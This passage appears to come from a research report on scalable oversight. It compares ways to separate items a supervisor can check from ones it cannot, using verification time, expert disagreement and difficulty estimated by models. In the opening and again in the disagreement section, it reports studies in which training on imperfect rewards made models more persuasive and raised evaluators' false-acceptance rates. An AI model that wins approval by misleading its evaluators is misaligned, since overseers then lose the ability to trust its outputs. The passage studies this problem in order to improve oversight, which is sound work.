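The split itself also partly determines how persuasive the responses become. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward for correct answers instead of the imperfect reward, and had people judge answers to 160 of the original questions. The models became more accurate, and false acceptances rose far less than before. Training on verdicts that are nearly always right therefore does little to make the model misleading, and error rates measured before training should remain more accurate afterward. Including items the supervisor judges unreliably in the easy part weakens this protection, because each false acceptance rewards the model for a mistake the supervisor missed.

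## Verification time as the dividing line

A supervisor who gets 40% of the verdicts on an item wrong in two minutes might or might not do much better in an hour, and an error rate measured with a single time limit can't show which. To find out, experimenters can reverse the definition of checkability. They fix the accuracy and look for the time limit that achieves it, instead of fixing the time limit and measuring accuracy.

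Let A(t) be the probability that the supervisor's verdict is correct when the supervisor has time t, with tools and reference material held constant. The *verification time* of an item at tolerance e is then

T(e) = the smallest t for which A(t) ≥ 1 − e.

If no amount of time is enough, the item has no finite verification time. As long as extra time never makes the supervisor worse, an item is checkable within a budget of t exactly when T(e) is at most t. (People do sometimes talk themselves out of a correct verdict, so it is worth confirming that accuracy stays high at longer budgets.)

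When most responses are good, a supervisor can reach the required accuracy in zero seconds by approving everything unread. Experimenters should therefore limit false acceptances too, and use the smallest time budget that meets both requirements.

### Costly items and hopeless items

In this invented example, a supervisor checks two items, and the table gives the share of correct verdicts after 2, 10 and 60 minutes.

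| Item | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Item A might be a summary of a long contract, which the supervisor can check against the contract clause by clause. Item B might be an argument in a field the supervisor never studied. An experimenter who allowed only two minutes for checking would find the same error rate for both.

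At a tolerance of 5%, A's verification time is between 10 and 60 minutes, so A is slow to check but checkable. B is not checkable within any time limit tried. After correcting for lucky guesses, the supervisor knows the right verdict after an hour 94% of the time on A and only 26% of the time on B. If every sixfold increase in time kept adding one percentage point, B would need 32 more such increases to reach 95% uncorrected accuracy, which would take far longer than the age of the universe. But the supervisor might have a sudden insight in the third hour, so the data don't show that B could never be checked.

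Something like B occurs in practice. On GPQA, skilled non-experts with web access spent over half an hour per question and still answered only about a third correctly, not far above chance.

A developer can deal with A by paying for the hour, but B requires a better supervisor, a better tool, or a model that generalizes well from other items. If the hard part of an easy-to-hard split consists mostly of items like A, a good result on the hard part shows that the model generalizes to items somebody could have checked anyway. Experimenters should therefore report how much of the hard part becomes checkable with a larger budget.

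### The time people spend

Letting people check responses at their own pace and recording when they finish would be much easier, but it is an unreliable way to measure verification time because people stop when they feel sure or get bored, even if their judgment is wrong. Some people don't check at all. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of participants said they do not verify a model's output, and for others the decision depended on how much was at stake.

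The time people spend reviewing a response also depends on what happened beforehand. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviewed a model's responses, some of which violated a constraint of the task. They spent an average of 80.7 seconds per response, but 55.0 seconds if the model had first asked them clarifying questions. Answering the questions may have made checking easier by reminding people what to look for, or it may have made them trust the response more. Only the second would be a problem for a developer, but the review times are consistent with both.

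Records from workplaces are even harder to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose management aimed to double each engineer's output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. Those that the company attributed to AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for author, month and size. This interval includes time when the change sat in a queue or the author was asleep, so it doesn't show that AI changes took 20% longer to check. The data also don't include whether the reviewers' verdicts were right.

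The study is more informative about the budget. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about as many changes as before and silently approved about twice as many. If reviewers' total hours stayed the same, each change got about half as much of their time. Some changes could then have become uncheckable in practice without any change in their verification time. (The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but as He and colleagues point out, that measure misses many defects.)

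The time needed to produce a response cannot substitute for verification time either. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants took 91.3% longer to write programs without a language model than with one, but screen recordings of 35 participants showed no obvious difference in how they verified the result. Sorting these tasks by production time would give a different order depending on whether the programmers had a language model.

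### Deadlines and unfinished checks

To measure A(t), the experimenter has to choose when the supervisor stops. A simple way is to randomly assign people to deadlines of, say, 2, 10 and 60 minutes and require a verdict when the time runs out. As before, nobody should judge the same item twice.

If supervisors choose when to stop, extra time can look harmful even when it helps. Suppose people spend two minutes on easy items and get 95% right, but spend ten minutes on difficult items and get 70% right. Accuracy then appears to fall with time, even though the extra eight minutes may have raised accuracy on the difficult items from 55% to 70%. How people trade speed against accuracy also depends on how they are paid, since someone paid per verdict has a reason to hurry. Paying for correct verdicts is better, and the description of the split should include the payment scheme.

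Deadlines leave some checks unfinished. Suppose ten people check a response with a ten-minute limit. Six finish, after 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 minutes, and the other four run out of time. Those four times are called *censored*, because the experimenter knows only that they exceed ten minutes. Leaving them out gives an average of 5.5 minutes, and entering them as ten minutes gives 7.3, both of which are too low. The unfinished checks don't distort the median, which is 7.5 minutes however long the other four would have taken.

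These times measure how long supervisors take to reach a verdict, but some verdicts are wrong. If five of the six finished verdicts are correct, the supervisors' accuracy at ten minutes is 83% if we ignore the unfinished checks, 50% if we count them as wrong, and 70% if we assume the other four people would have tossed a coin. The right choice depends on what the developer does with unfinished checks. Discarding them keeps wrong verdicts out of the training data, while approving by default turns every unfinished check of a bad response into a false acceptance.

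Item B's verification time is also censored. Because the data end at 60 minutes, the experimenter cannot tell an item that needs 70 minutes from one that no amount of time would settle, and should therefore record "more than 60 minutes" rather than "infinite".

With 35 verdicts at each of the three deadlines, a single item takes 42 hours of people's time, so experimenters will usually have to pool similar items. Pooling carries the same risk of hiding a few bad items in a good group.

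### QuALITY's hurried and patient readers

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used a time limit to build the hard half of a reading-comprehension dataset. Freelance writers wrote four-option questions about long passages and earned a bonus for every clear question that readers under the time limit mostly got wrong. Wen and colleagues later took their reading questions from this dataset.

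Five hurried readers tried each question. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked, but then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage. After the passage disappeared, they had five more seconds to choose an answer. The researchers scored unanswered questions as wrong. Another three or five readers had no time limit. They read the whole passage and answered all 20 questions about it, which took an estimated 50 to 60 minutes.

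A question went into the hard subset if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, a majority vote had settled the correct answer, and the untimed readers considered the question clear. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 met all three conditions.

Hurried readers answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Individual untimed readers agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time, although their own votes had helped decide it. For a fairer test, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question, again without the 45-second limit. Their majority answer was correct for 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

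Most of the hard questions are therefore like item A. A patient reader can answer them, so an easy-to-hard experiment on QuALITY mostly tests generalization to questions that take longer. Some of the remaining 11% may be like item B, but others may have a wrong answer key.

Besides reading time, the labels depend on the round of data collection and on chance. Hurried readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search, so a question could count as hard in one round and easy in another. With only five readers, a question that hurried readers get right 60% of the time still has about a 32% chance of ending up in the hard subset.

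Hurried readers may also have guessed the answers to some easy questions without finding anything in the text. A model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3% on the whole test set and 38.2% on the hard part, which implies about 48% on the easy part. Difficulty also varied with the type of text. Of the questions about stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, 54.7% were hard, compared with 26.2% of those about a mixed group of nonfiction articles.

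This may carry over only partly to instructions. The untimed readers needed about three minutes per question only because they spread the reading over 20 questions. A supervisor checking a single response would still have to read the whole passage. If the instruction was "summarize this story", the supervisor would also have to check every claim in the summary and notice what it left out. A 45-second deadline would then make almost every item hard, since Wen and colleagues' judges struggled even with three minutes and a much narrower task.

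### A long but mechanical check

Suppose a user asks a model to copy 3,000 values from a set of bar charts into a table. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026), people with a purpose-built tool took 31.73 seconds on average to verify 15 such values, or about two seconds each. At that pace, checking the whole table takes about an hour and three quarters. A ten-minute cutoff would put this item in the hard part, although anyone who can read a bar chart can check every value.

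A cutoff on total verification time therefore sorts items partly by length. If the model does well on the hard items, it may only have generalized from short tables to long ones. Training on the long table also carries little risk, because the supervisor can judge it correctly and the only obstacle is paying for the supervisor's time.

One remedy is to split the check into the smallest pieces that a supervisor can judge separately and use the verification time of the hardest piece. For the table of values, that would be a few seconds. For a six-hundred-line function whose parts all affect one another, there may be no useful way to split the check, so the hardest piece is close to the whole function. The experimenter would still have to confirm that people stay attentive for nearly two hours. If a script can do the counting, as with "write exactly 1,000 words", this problem does not arise.

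### A quick, confident and wrong verdict

A fast verdict may mean that the supervisor skipped the check, so an experimenter without an answer key can go badly wrong by treating it as a sign of an easy item. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers, who were apparently prompted language models, checked drafts that could contain a wrong figure. The drafter's real error rate was 30%. When the reviewers were told it was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through.

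The misinformed reviewers saved a notional 21 minutes of checking per draft, so their drafts would have looked like the easy ones, even though the drafts were just as checkable as before. Across the whole experiment, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, while the 16 that missed an error had never looked at such a line. People may behave differently, though they too sometimes approve a document because a trusted colleague wrote it.

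In that experiment, a few more minutes would have corrected the verdict. But people can also take the time to check and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators made many more mistakes on the trained model's programs but spent only slightly longer on them, so the time they spent was almost useless as a sign of those mistakes.

Verification time as defined above avoids both mistakes because a wrong verdict never counts towards the required accuracy, no matter how long the supervisor took to reach it. But like the error rate, it requires known answers. Without them, researchers can measure only how long people spend checking, which can be shortest where they are most complacent.

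### A proof with and without a machine-checked version

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Checking a major result can take far longer than producing it. Experts typically need months or even years, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

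Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This check usually takes minutes or hours. The same mathematicians can therefore need very different amounts of time to verify the same theorem, depending on whether a Lean version exists.

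Without one, even experts make slow progress. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant. Only one of the seven was verified in Lean. He expects acceptance to take time. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of their favorite problems. For that reader, the manuscript may be closer to item B than to item A until somebody rewrites it.

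Training would multiply the time spent checking, since a developer needs verdicts on a great many attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on grading long proofs for training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

Finding an error in a proof can be much quicker than establishing that there is none. A reader can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, but has to check the whole proof before accepting it. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Experimenters who tested supervisors only on proofs with obvious errors would wrongly conclude that proofs are quick to check.

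The Lean version still leaves the supervisor some work. According to Techno-Science, Lean helps to verify a result's logical consistency but does not establish that the result is new or important. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the user asked. Lean would accept a proof that every even number both greater than 10 and less than 10 is the sum of two primes, because there are no such numbers. This check is unnecessary if the instruction already contains the formal statement. But if the model writes the statement, training it to produce proofs that Lean accepts could reward it for proving something easier than what the user wanted.

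A split by verification time would thus put many of the formalized results in the easy part and the others in the hard part, regardless of how deep the mathematics is. This divides the results by format, but here the format does change what a supervisor can judge.

The release could also supply test items with known answers. OpenAI plans to add more Lean versions, so an experimenter could ask mathematicians to judge the written proofs now, with different deadlines, and compare their verdicts with the Lean results later. The comparison would need care because whoever formalizes a proof may repair a gap in it. In that case the theorem would be correct, but a mathematician who had rejected the written proof would also have been right.

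## Expert disagreement as the dividing line

An experimenter can measure disagreement without knowing the correct verdicts in advance, unlike error rates or verification times. The experimenter shows the same response to several judges, collects their verdicts separately and compares them. This works even for instructions where nobody has settled the correct verdict, such as "make this module easier to maintain", which are the ones a developer most needs to classify. Under this rule, an item would count as checkable if judges mostly agree on it and uncheckable if they often disagree.

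The judges have to resemble the supervisor. Ten cardiologists may agree about a response that a supervisor without medical training couldn't judge at all.

### Measuring disagreement

The *disagreement rate* of an item is the share of pairs of judges who give different verdicts. If x judges approve a response and y reject it, the rate is

d = 2xy / (n(n − 1)), where n = x + y.

With three approvals and two rejections, d = 12/20 = 0.6. Counting pairs is better than checking whether any judge dissented, because each added judge makes a dissent more likely. If each judge has a 10% chance of dissenting, there is at least one dissent 27% of the time with three judges and 65% of the time with ten.

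With only two judges, d is either 0 or 1. If 80% of a large pool of judges would approve a response, two picked at random would agree 68% of the time, so the item would usually appear undisputed. Labeling individual items by disagreement therefore takes many verdicts per item, as labeling them by error rate does.

Some agreement also happens by luck. Suppose two judges each approve 80 of 100 responses. They both approve 70, both reject 10, and split on 20, so they agree 80% of the time. But if they had approved 80% at random without reading anything, they would have agreed 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Cohen's *kappa* measures how far they got beyond that:

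kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's *alpha* has the same endpoints, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that it also handles more than two judges and missing verdicts.

This correction can change the result completely. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labeled each sample of how an AI agent handled a risky situation. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four people sorted a model's responses into three classes. The third example is HealthBench, a 2025 set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians decided whether a response met a written criterion, and Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed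 60,896 of their verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

| Study | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AURA-Eval* | 77.1% | about 11% | 0.74 (alpha) |
| *Are You Sure You're Sure?* | 77.6% | about 39% | 0.63 (kappa) |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | about 78% | about 65% | about 0.38 (kappa) |

The chance figures and the last kappa are calculated here from the published numbers. Judges are less likely to agree by chance when they have more labels to choose from. HealthBench has only two labels, and the physicians chose the favorable one 77% of the time, so they would often agree by chance.

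Kappa and alpha describe a set of items, because chance agreement depends on how often judges use each label across the set. An experimenter can therefore use d to label each item, and kappa to check that the judges don't agree merely because they approve most items.

Agreement also depends on how fine the labels are. *Multi-SFT* (2026) merged its two best quality labels before calculating agreement, because annotators often used the second-best label for borderline cases. This is sensible if the distinction doesn't matter for training, but merging labels can only raise the observed agreement, even though the annotators' judgments are no better.

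### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two judges give a yes-or-no verdict, and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the other. They disagree if the first is wrong and the second is right, or the other way round, so

d = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

This is 0.18 for both e = 0.1 and e = 0.9, so an item that nearly everyone gets wrong looks as settled as one that nearly everyone gets right. The disagreement rule would put both in the easy part, and the supervisor would give the model the wrong reward nine times out of ten on the item with e = 0.9.

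The assumption that judges do better than chance, which would let an experimenter always pick the lower error rate, fails for persuasive responses, where it matters most. In one of Wen, Zhong and colleagues' settings, training the model raised evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%. If every question had the average error rate and evaluators erred independently, their disagreement rate would have barely changed, from 49.0% to 48.6%, so an experimenter who measured only disagreement would have missed the increase in errors.

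Experts can be unanimously wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly traveled. Physicists widely accepted it in the 19th century without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have approved, with hardly any dissent, a response that relied on the aether.

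When nearly all judges contradict an answer key, either the judges or the key may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed statistics exam questions that at most one of the tested models had answered correctly. Two of these had a wrong key. The others were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see. The researchers had to go back to the exam materials to tell these cases apart.

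High disagreement is more informative than low disagreement. If a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, exactly one of two judges is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a fraction d of such questions, their average error rate is therefore at least d/2, whether or not they err independently. Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22% of HealthBench verdicts, so at least about 11% of the verdicts were wrong, assuming that every criterion had a correct verdict. If an experimenter tolerates an error rate of at most 10%, the set as a whole fails, and the experimenter can know this without knowing any of the correct answers. Low disagreement can't show that a set passes, because both judges can give the same wrong answer.

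### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistakes. If c is the correlation between two judges' errors, the formula becomes

d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − c).

Two independent judges who are each wrong 30% of the time disagree on 42% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they disagree on only 16.8%, which is less than two independent judges who are each wrong 10% of the time. Choosing items by low disagreement can therefore favor those on which the judges share a misconception.

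Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems may be even more likely than people to make the same mistakes as each other, because they can share weights, training data and training methods. In the extreme case, an experimenter who asks the same model twice learns mainly how random its verdicts are.

Two different models can agree on almost every item and still make many of the same errors. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether models had reasoned explicitly in their outputs, a yes-or-no question on which the two judges agreed for 97.3% of 572,645 outputs. If the judges had equal error rates and erred independently, each would be wrong about 1.4% of the time (or right that rarely, which seems unlikely for this task). If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.9, the same agreement would be compatible with an error rate of about 16%. More outputs would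 measure the agreement more precisely but wouldn't reveal the correlation, which requires items with known answers or some other outside check.

### Four causes of disagreement

Judges can disagree because one was careless, one lacked some knowledge, the instruction was ambiguous, or the question has no determinate answer. Only disagreement caused by missing knowledge shows where a supervisor's competence ends.

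The instruction to rewrite the function `peak` can illustrate all four. A careless judge might forget to try a list of negative numbers. A judge who doesn't know that Python's `sort()` changes the original list would miss that one of the rewrites changes it. Two judges who both know this might still disagree about whether "same output" allows the change. And if the user had asked for the more elegant of two correct versions, there might be no right answer.

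If an experimenter puts every item that experts disagree on in the hard part, the experiment no longer tests what happens beyond the supervisor's competence. When experts disagree because an item is ambiguous, a model that does badly on it may have chosen the other reading. Other disagreements arise because a judge was careless, and an attentive supervisor could check those items, so a model that does well on them has not generalized beyond what such a supervisor could check.

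Ambiguity can be hard to notice. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the researchers' own scores for 1,200 texts with a model's. The scores agreed less on instruction following than on the other criteria. In 176 cases, the researchers rated the response as weakly related to the instruction, while the model rated it as strongly related. In many of these cases, the response to an instruction such as "Explain a belief" explained what a belief is, but the researchers apparently expected an explanation of a particular belief. Once they allowed for this mismatch, agreement came close to that on the other criteria.

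Annotators sometimes disagree because of a flaw in the response. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, their kappa fell from 0.63 on complete responses to 0.14 on those cut off by a length limit. Only ten responses were cut off, but more expertise would hardly have helped anyone grade the missing text.

Low agreement alone cannot show that a question has no determinate answer. In *GAIN* (2026), people decided whether someone facing a workplace-style dilemma should comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate the decision. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.11), and the researchers concluded that the dilemmas lacked a single correct answer. That conclusion is plausible given how they designed the dilemmas, but careless judges or unclear descriptions could have produced the same low agreement.

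### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time and asking for new verdicts. The table gives the expected results.

| Cause | The same judge judges again later | Judges exchange reasons | Someone clarifies the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | verdict often changes | the careless judge concedes quickly | little change |
| Missing knowledge | changes if the judge was guessing | they agree if someone supplies the missing fact | little change |
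| Ambiguous instruction | usually stays the same | they discover that they read it differently | disagreement falls |
| No determinate answer | usually stays the same | they understand each other and still disagree | disagreement remains |

Repeated judgments measure how often judges disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own earlier verdict only 53% of the time. If judges disagree with each other no more often than they disagree with themselves, their disagreement is little evidence of a stable difference in knowledge or interpretation. Guessing and carelessness can both make judges inconsistent. To tell them apart, the experimenter can pay for accuracy and allow more time, which should help a careless judge much more than one who is guessing out of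 ignorance.

Repeats can also show that judges disagree with each other even though each is consistent. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) included duplicate questions to measure consistency. Its five annotators agreed least on whether a response stayed within its proper scope. One annotator rated 1 of 30 outputs below target on this criterion, and another rated 13 below target. The paper attributes the gap to different readings of the scoring guide, so adding another drug discovery expert probably wouldn't have resolved it.

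An easy way to test an instruction for ambiguity is to ask judges to restate it before they see any response. For "Explain a belief", one judge might write "pick a belief and explain it" and another "say what a belief is". The experimenter can then rewrite the instruction so that it has only one of these meanings and collect new verdicts. The new disagreement rate applies only to the new wording. If users type the original wording, the experimenter may want to keep it and record it as ambiguous.

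Discussion can uncover both missing facts and different interpretations. In *ICLE++* (2026), essay raters disagreed about whether a thesis that is clear but never stated deserves a high score for clarity, and they resolved this by discussing what the criterion meant. However, people also give in to a confident or senior colleague. After the discussion, judges should therefore write down their second verdicts privately and say what changed their minds. "I hadn't seen line 12" suggests carelessness, and "I didn't know that theorem" suggests missing knowledge. Even with these precautions, agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the verdict is correct.

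Judges can also report problems directly. The guidelines in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tell annotators to flag ambiguous criteria or missing context rather than guess. Annotators for *Multi-SFT* could mark an instruction as incoherent separately from judging the response. *AURA-Eval* gives reasons for dropping eight samples after human review: four had an ambiguous context and four allowed more than one defensible label. An easy-to-hard experiment should keep a similar record and either leave such items out of both the easy and hard parts or report them separately.

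### What physicians disagree about

Physicians had separately tagged HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, so two of the causes can be compared on thousands of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing. They found it in 13.4% of cases where only the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty.

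Unsettled medicine does not make physicians disagree more. They can agree on how to answer an open question, for example by approving a response that describes the evidence as mixed. Splitting questions by disagreement would therefore put many that describe patients incompletely into the hard part, without especially selecting those that medicine has not settled.

The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and other explanations do no better. Few physicians were much stricter than the rest, and no two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably. Features such as word count and response length predicted disagreement with a score of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This low score counts against disagreement merely reflecting topic or length, but it would also be low if much of the disagreement were random. The data cannot show whether it was, because 94.1%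 of the cases had only two judges and no physician judged the same case twice.

Disagreement also depended on the response. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad responses and to split on those in between, though part of this pattern is automatic because the same verdicts were used to measure quality. A better model could therefore lower the disagreement rate on a question without making the physicians any more able to judge a subtle mistake.

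### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

The answer keys that other measures rely on also depend on expert agreement. Experts other than its writer validated each GPQA question. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had reviewers with graduate degrees screen 2,500 very difficult questions from over a hundred subjects, but the reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Their approval could therefore mean only that a question looked suitable.

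Phan and colleagues later examined two samples of 200 questions, letting the original authors answer objections, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, and counting questions with only one dissenting expert would have raised it to 25%. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of information essential for confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper. This disagreement came from missing knowledge, and the majority could easily have been the ones who lacked it.

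FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, reached a higher figure. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it used human review and AI analysis to compare the answers with published literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the literature contradicted about 30% of the 321 answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. Phan and colleagues object that some questions draw on the question writers' own experiments, which outsiders may be unable to confirm from the literature. A conflict with published work is strong evidence against an answer, but the question writer may occasionally be right.

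In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports an incorrect or physically impossible answer for 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions. It also reports questions with more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard. A model that used one million would be marked wrong, and two competent judges could disagree about its answer even if neither lacked any knowledge.

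The organizers' selection method probably made wrong answer keys more common. They kept questions that leading models failed, and a model that answers correctly will "fail" a question with a wrong key. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of these were kept, they would account for 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or about 16%. Any experimenter who selects hard items by looking for failures runs the same risk.

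The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs concerned only notation or the accompanying explanation, so not all of the 73% that were repaired or left uncertain had wrong answers. The uncertain questions include some on which experts still disagreed, some with unstated assumptions and some that need knowledge the reviewers lacked. Zhai and colleagues labeled the source of uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it, which is much more useful to an experimenter than a disagreement rate.

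Among the questions that failed the first check, reviewers judged 36.8% of mathematics answers invalid and most of the rest valid, but they left about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities uncertain. Splitting questions by unresolved disagreement would therefore partly split them by subject. Some of this difference between subjects comes from the reviewers' policy of leaving questions uncertain in fields where correctness is harder to establish.

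### Do people agree on whether a response follows an instruction?

Published agreement figures for instruction following vary enormously, mostly because researchers ask judges different things. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), two experts decided whether each of 250 responses complied with one specific constraint, and their agreement was 0.94. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each response in a conversation. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. (The first figure may not be corrected for chance, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.)

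The conversation study also gives some support to the disagreement rule. On a yes-or-no version of the task, a model's verdicts matched the most common human label 93% of the time when all five people agreed, 80% when three or four did, and 75.5% when only two did. Unanimous human verdicts are therefore easier for a different kind of judge to reproduce. They may also be more accurate, but the model could share the people's mistakes.

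*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what an experimenter would need. It broke instructions into separate constraints, and two college students judged each response against every constraint that a script could not check. Agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for the first verdicts and 0.87 in a later round of cross-checking, after an inspector re-examined disagreements and the annotators discussed them.

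Even careful people had more trouble finding violations than confirming compliance. They scored 0.923 on constraints that a response followed and 0.744 on those it violated, on a measure that combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of those findings that are correct. Violations made up only about a quarter of the cases, which lowers the second score somewhat. But a missed violation is a false acceptance, and two judges who miss the same one count as agreeing.

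These figures don't show where the students' competence ended, because the researchers had already removed instructions that were ambiguous or required highly specialized knowledge. This filtering was reasonable for a benchmark of judge models, and it removed much of the disagreement caused by unclear wording. But it also removed the specialist instructions that an easy-to-hard experiment would need for its hard part.

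## Difficulty estimated by models as the dividing line

Error rates, verification times and disagreement rates require human judges. Showing that a single item is checkable takes 35 verdicts, or almost six hours at ten minutes each. Models can attempt the same item many times at little cost, and often someone has already run them. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues copied the results they needed from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that recorded how models did on standard benchmarks. For each of their six main datasets, they had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models.

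Collecting many answers from models also allows finer grading of difficulty. MATH has five difficulty levels, and an expert who rates questions as easy, medium or hard gives only three, but Kordi and colleagues could sort each dataset into ten equal groups. An experimenter could train on the groups that models find easy and treat the rest as questions the supervisor cannot check.

### Loss at several training sizes

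*Minimum description length* (MDL) treats an item as difficult if models still assign a low probability to its correct answer after training on similar items. The name comes from data compression, where answers that a model predicts well take fewer bits to record.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used MDL as one of seven measures of difficulty. They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each separately on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples. For each item, they recorded the probability that each trained version assigned to the correct answer, then averaged over the five training sizes and the four models. The following invented example uses one model and two four-option questions.

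| Item | 5 examples | 20 | 80 | 340 | 900 | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.25 |

The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct answer. MDL usually averages the losses, while Hase and colleagues averaged the probabilities, but D is harder by either measure. The model learns to answer C from a few hundred examples but is still close to guessing on D after 900.

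The method needs models that sometimes succeed. Hase and colleagues left MDL out when they compared difficulty measures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, because their small models did extremely badly on those problems. If models fail on nearly every item, their losses do little to separate hard items from very hard ones.

### Item response theory

*Item response theory* (IRT) comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together, using only a record of who got what right. Kordi and colleagues used its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, with language models as the test-takers:

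P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance at a difficulty of 1, and a 12% chance at a difficulty of 3. This chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed answers.

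Rearranging the formula gives difficulty = ability − ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers from models of that ability. Suppose only strong models, with an ability of 2, attempted one item. If 73% got it right, its difficulty is 2 − ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1. If only weak models, with an ability of 0, attempted another item and 50% got it right, its difficulty is 0. The first item is harder even though a larger share of the models that attempted it got it right.

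This adjustment matters only when different models attempt different items. If every model attempts every item, as is normal for a leaderboard dataset, the Rasch model ranks the items by the share of models that got them right.

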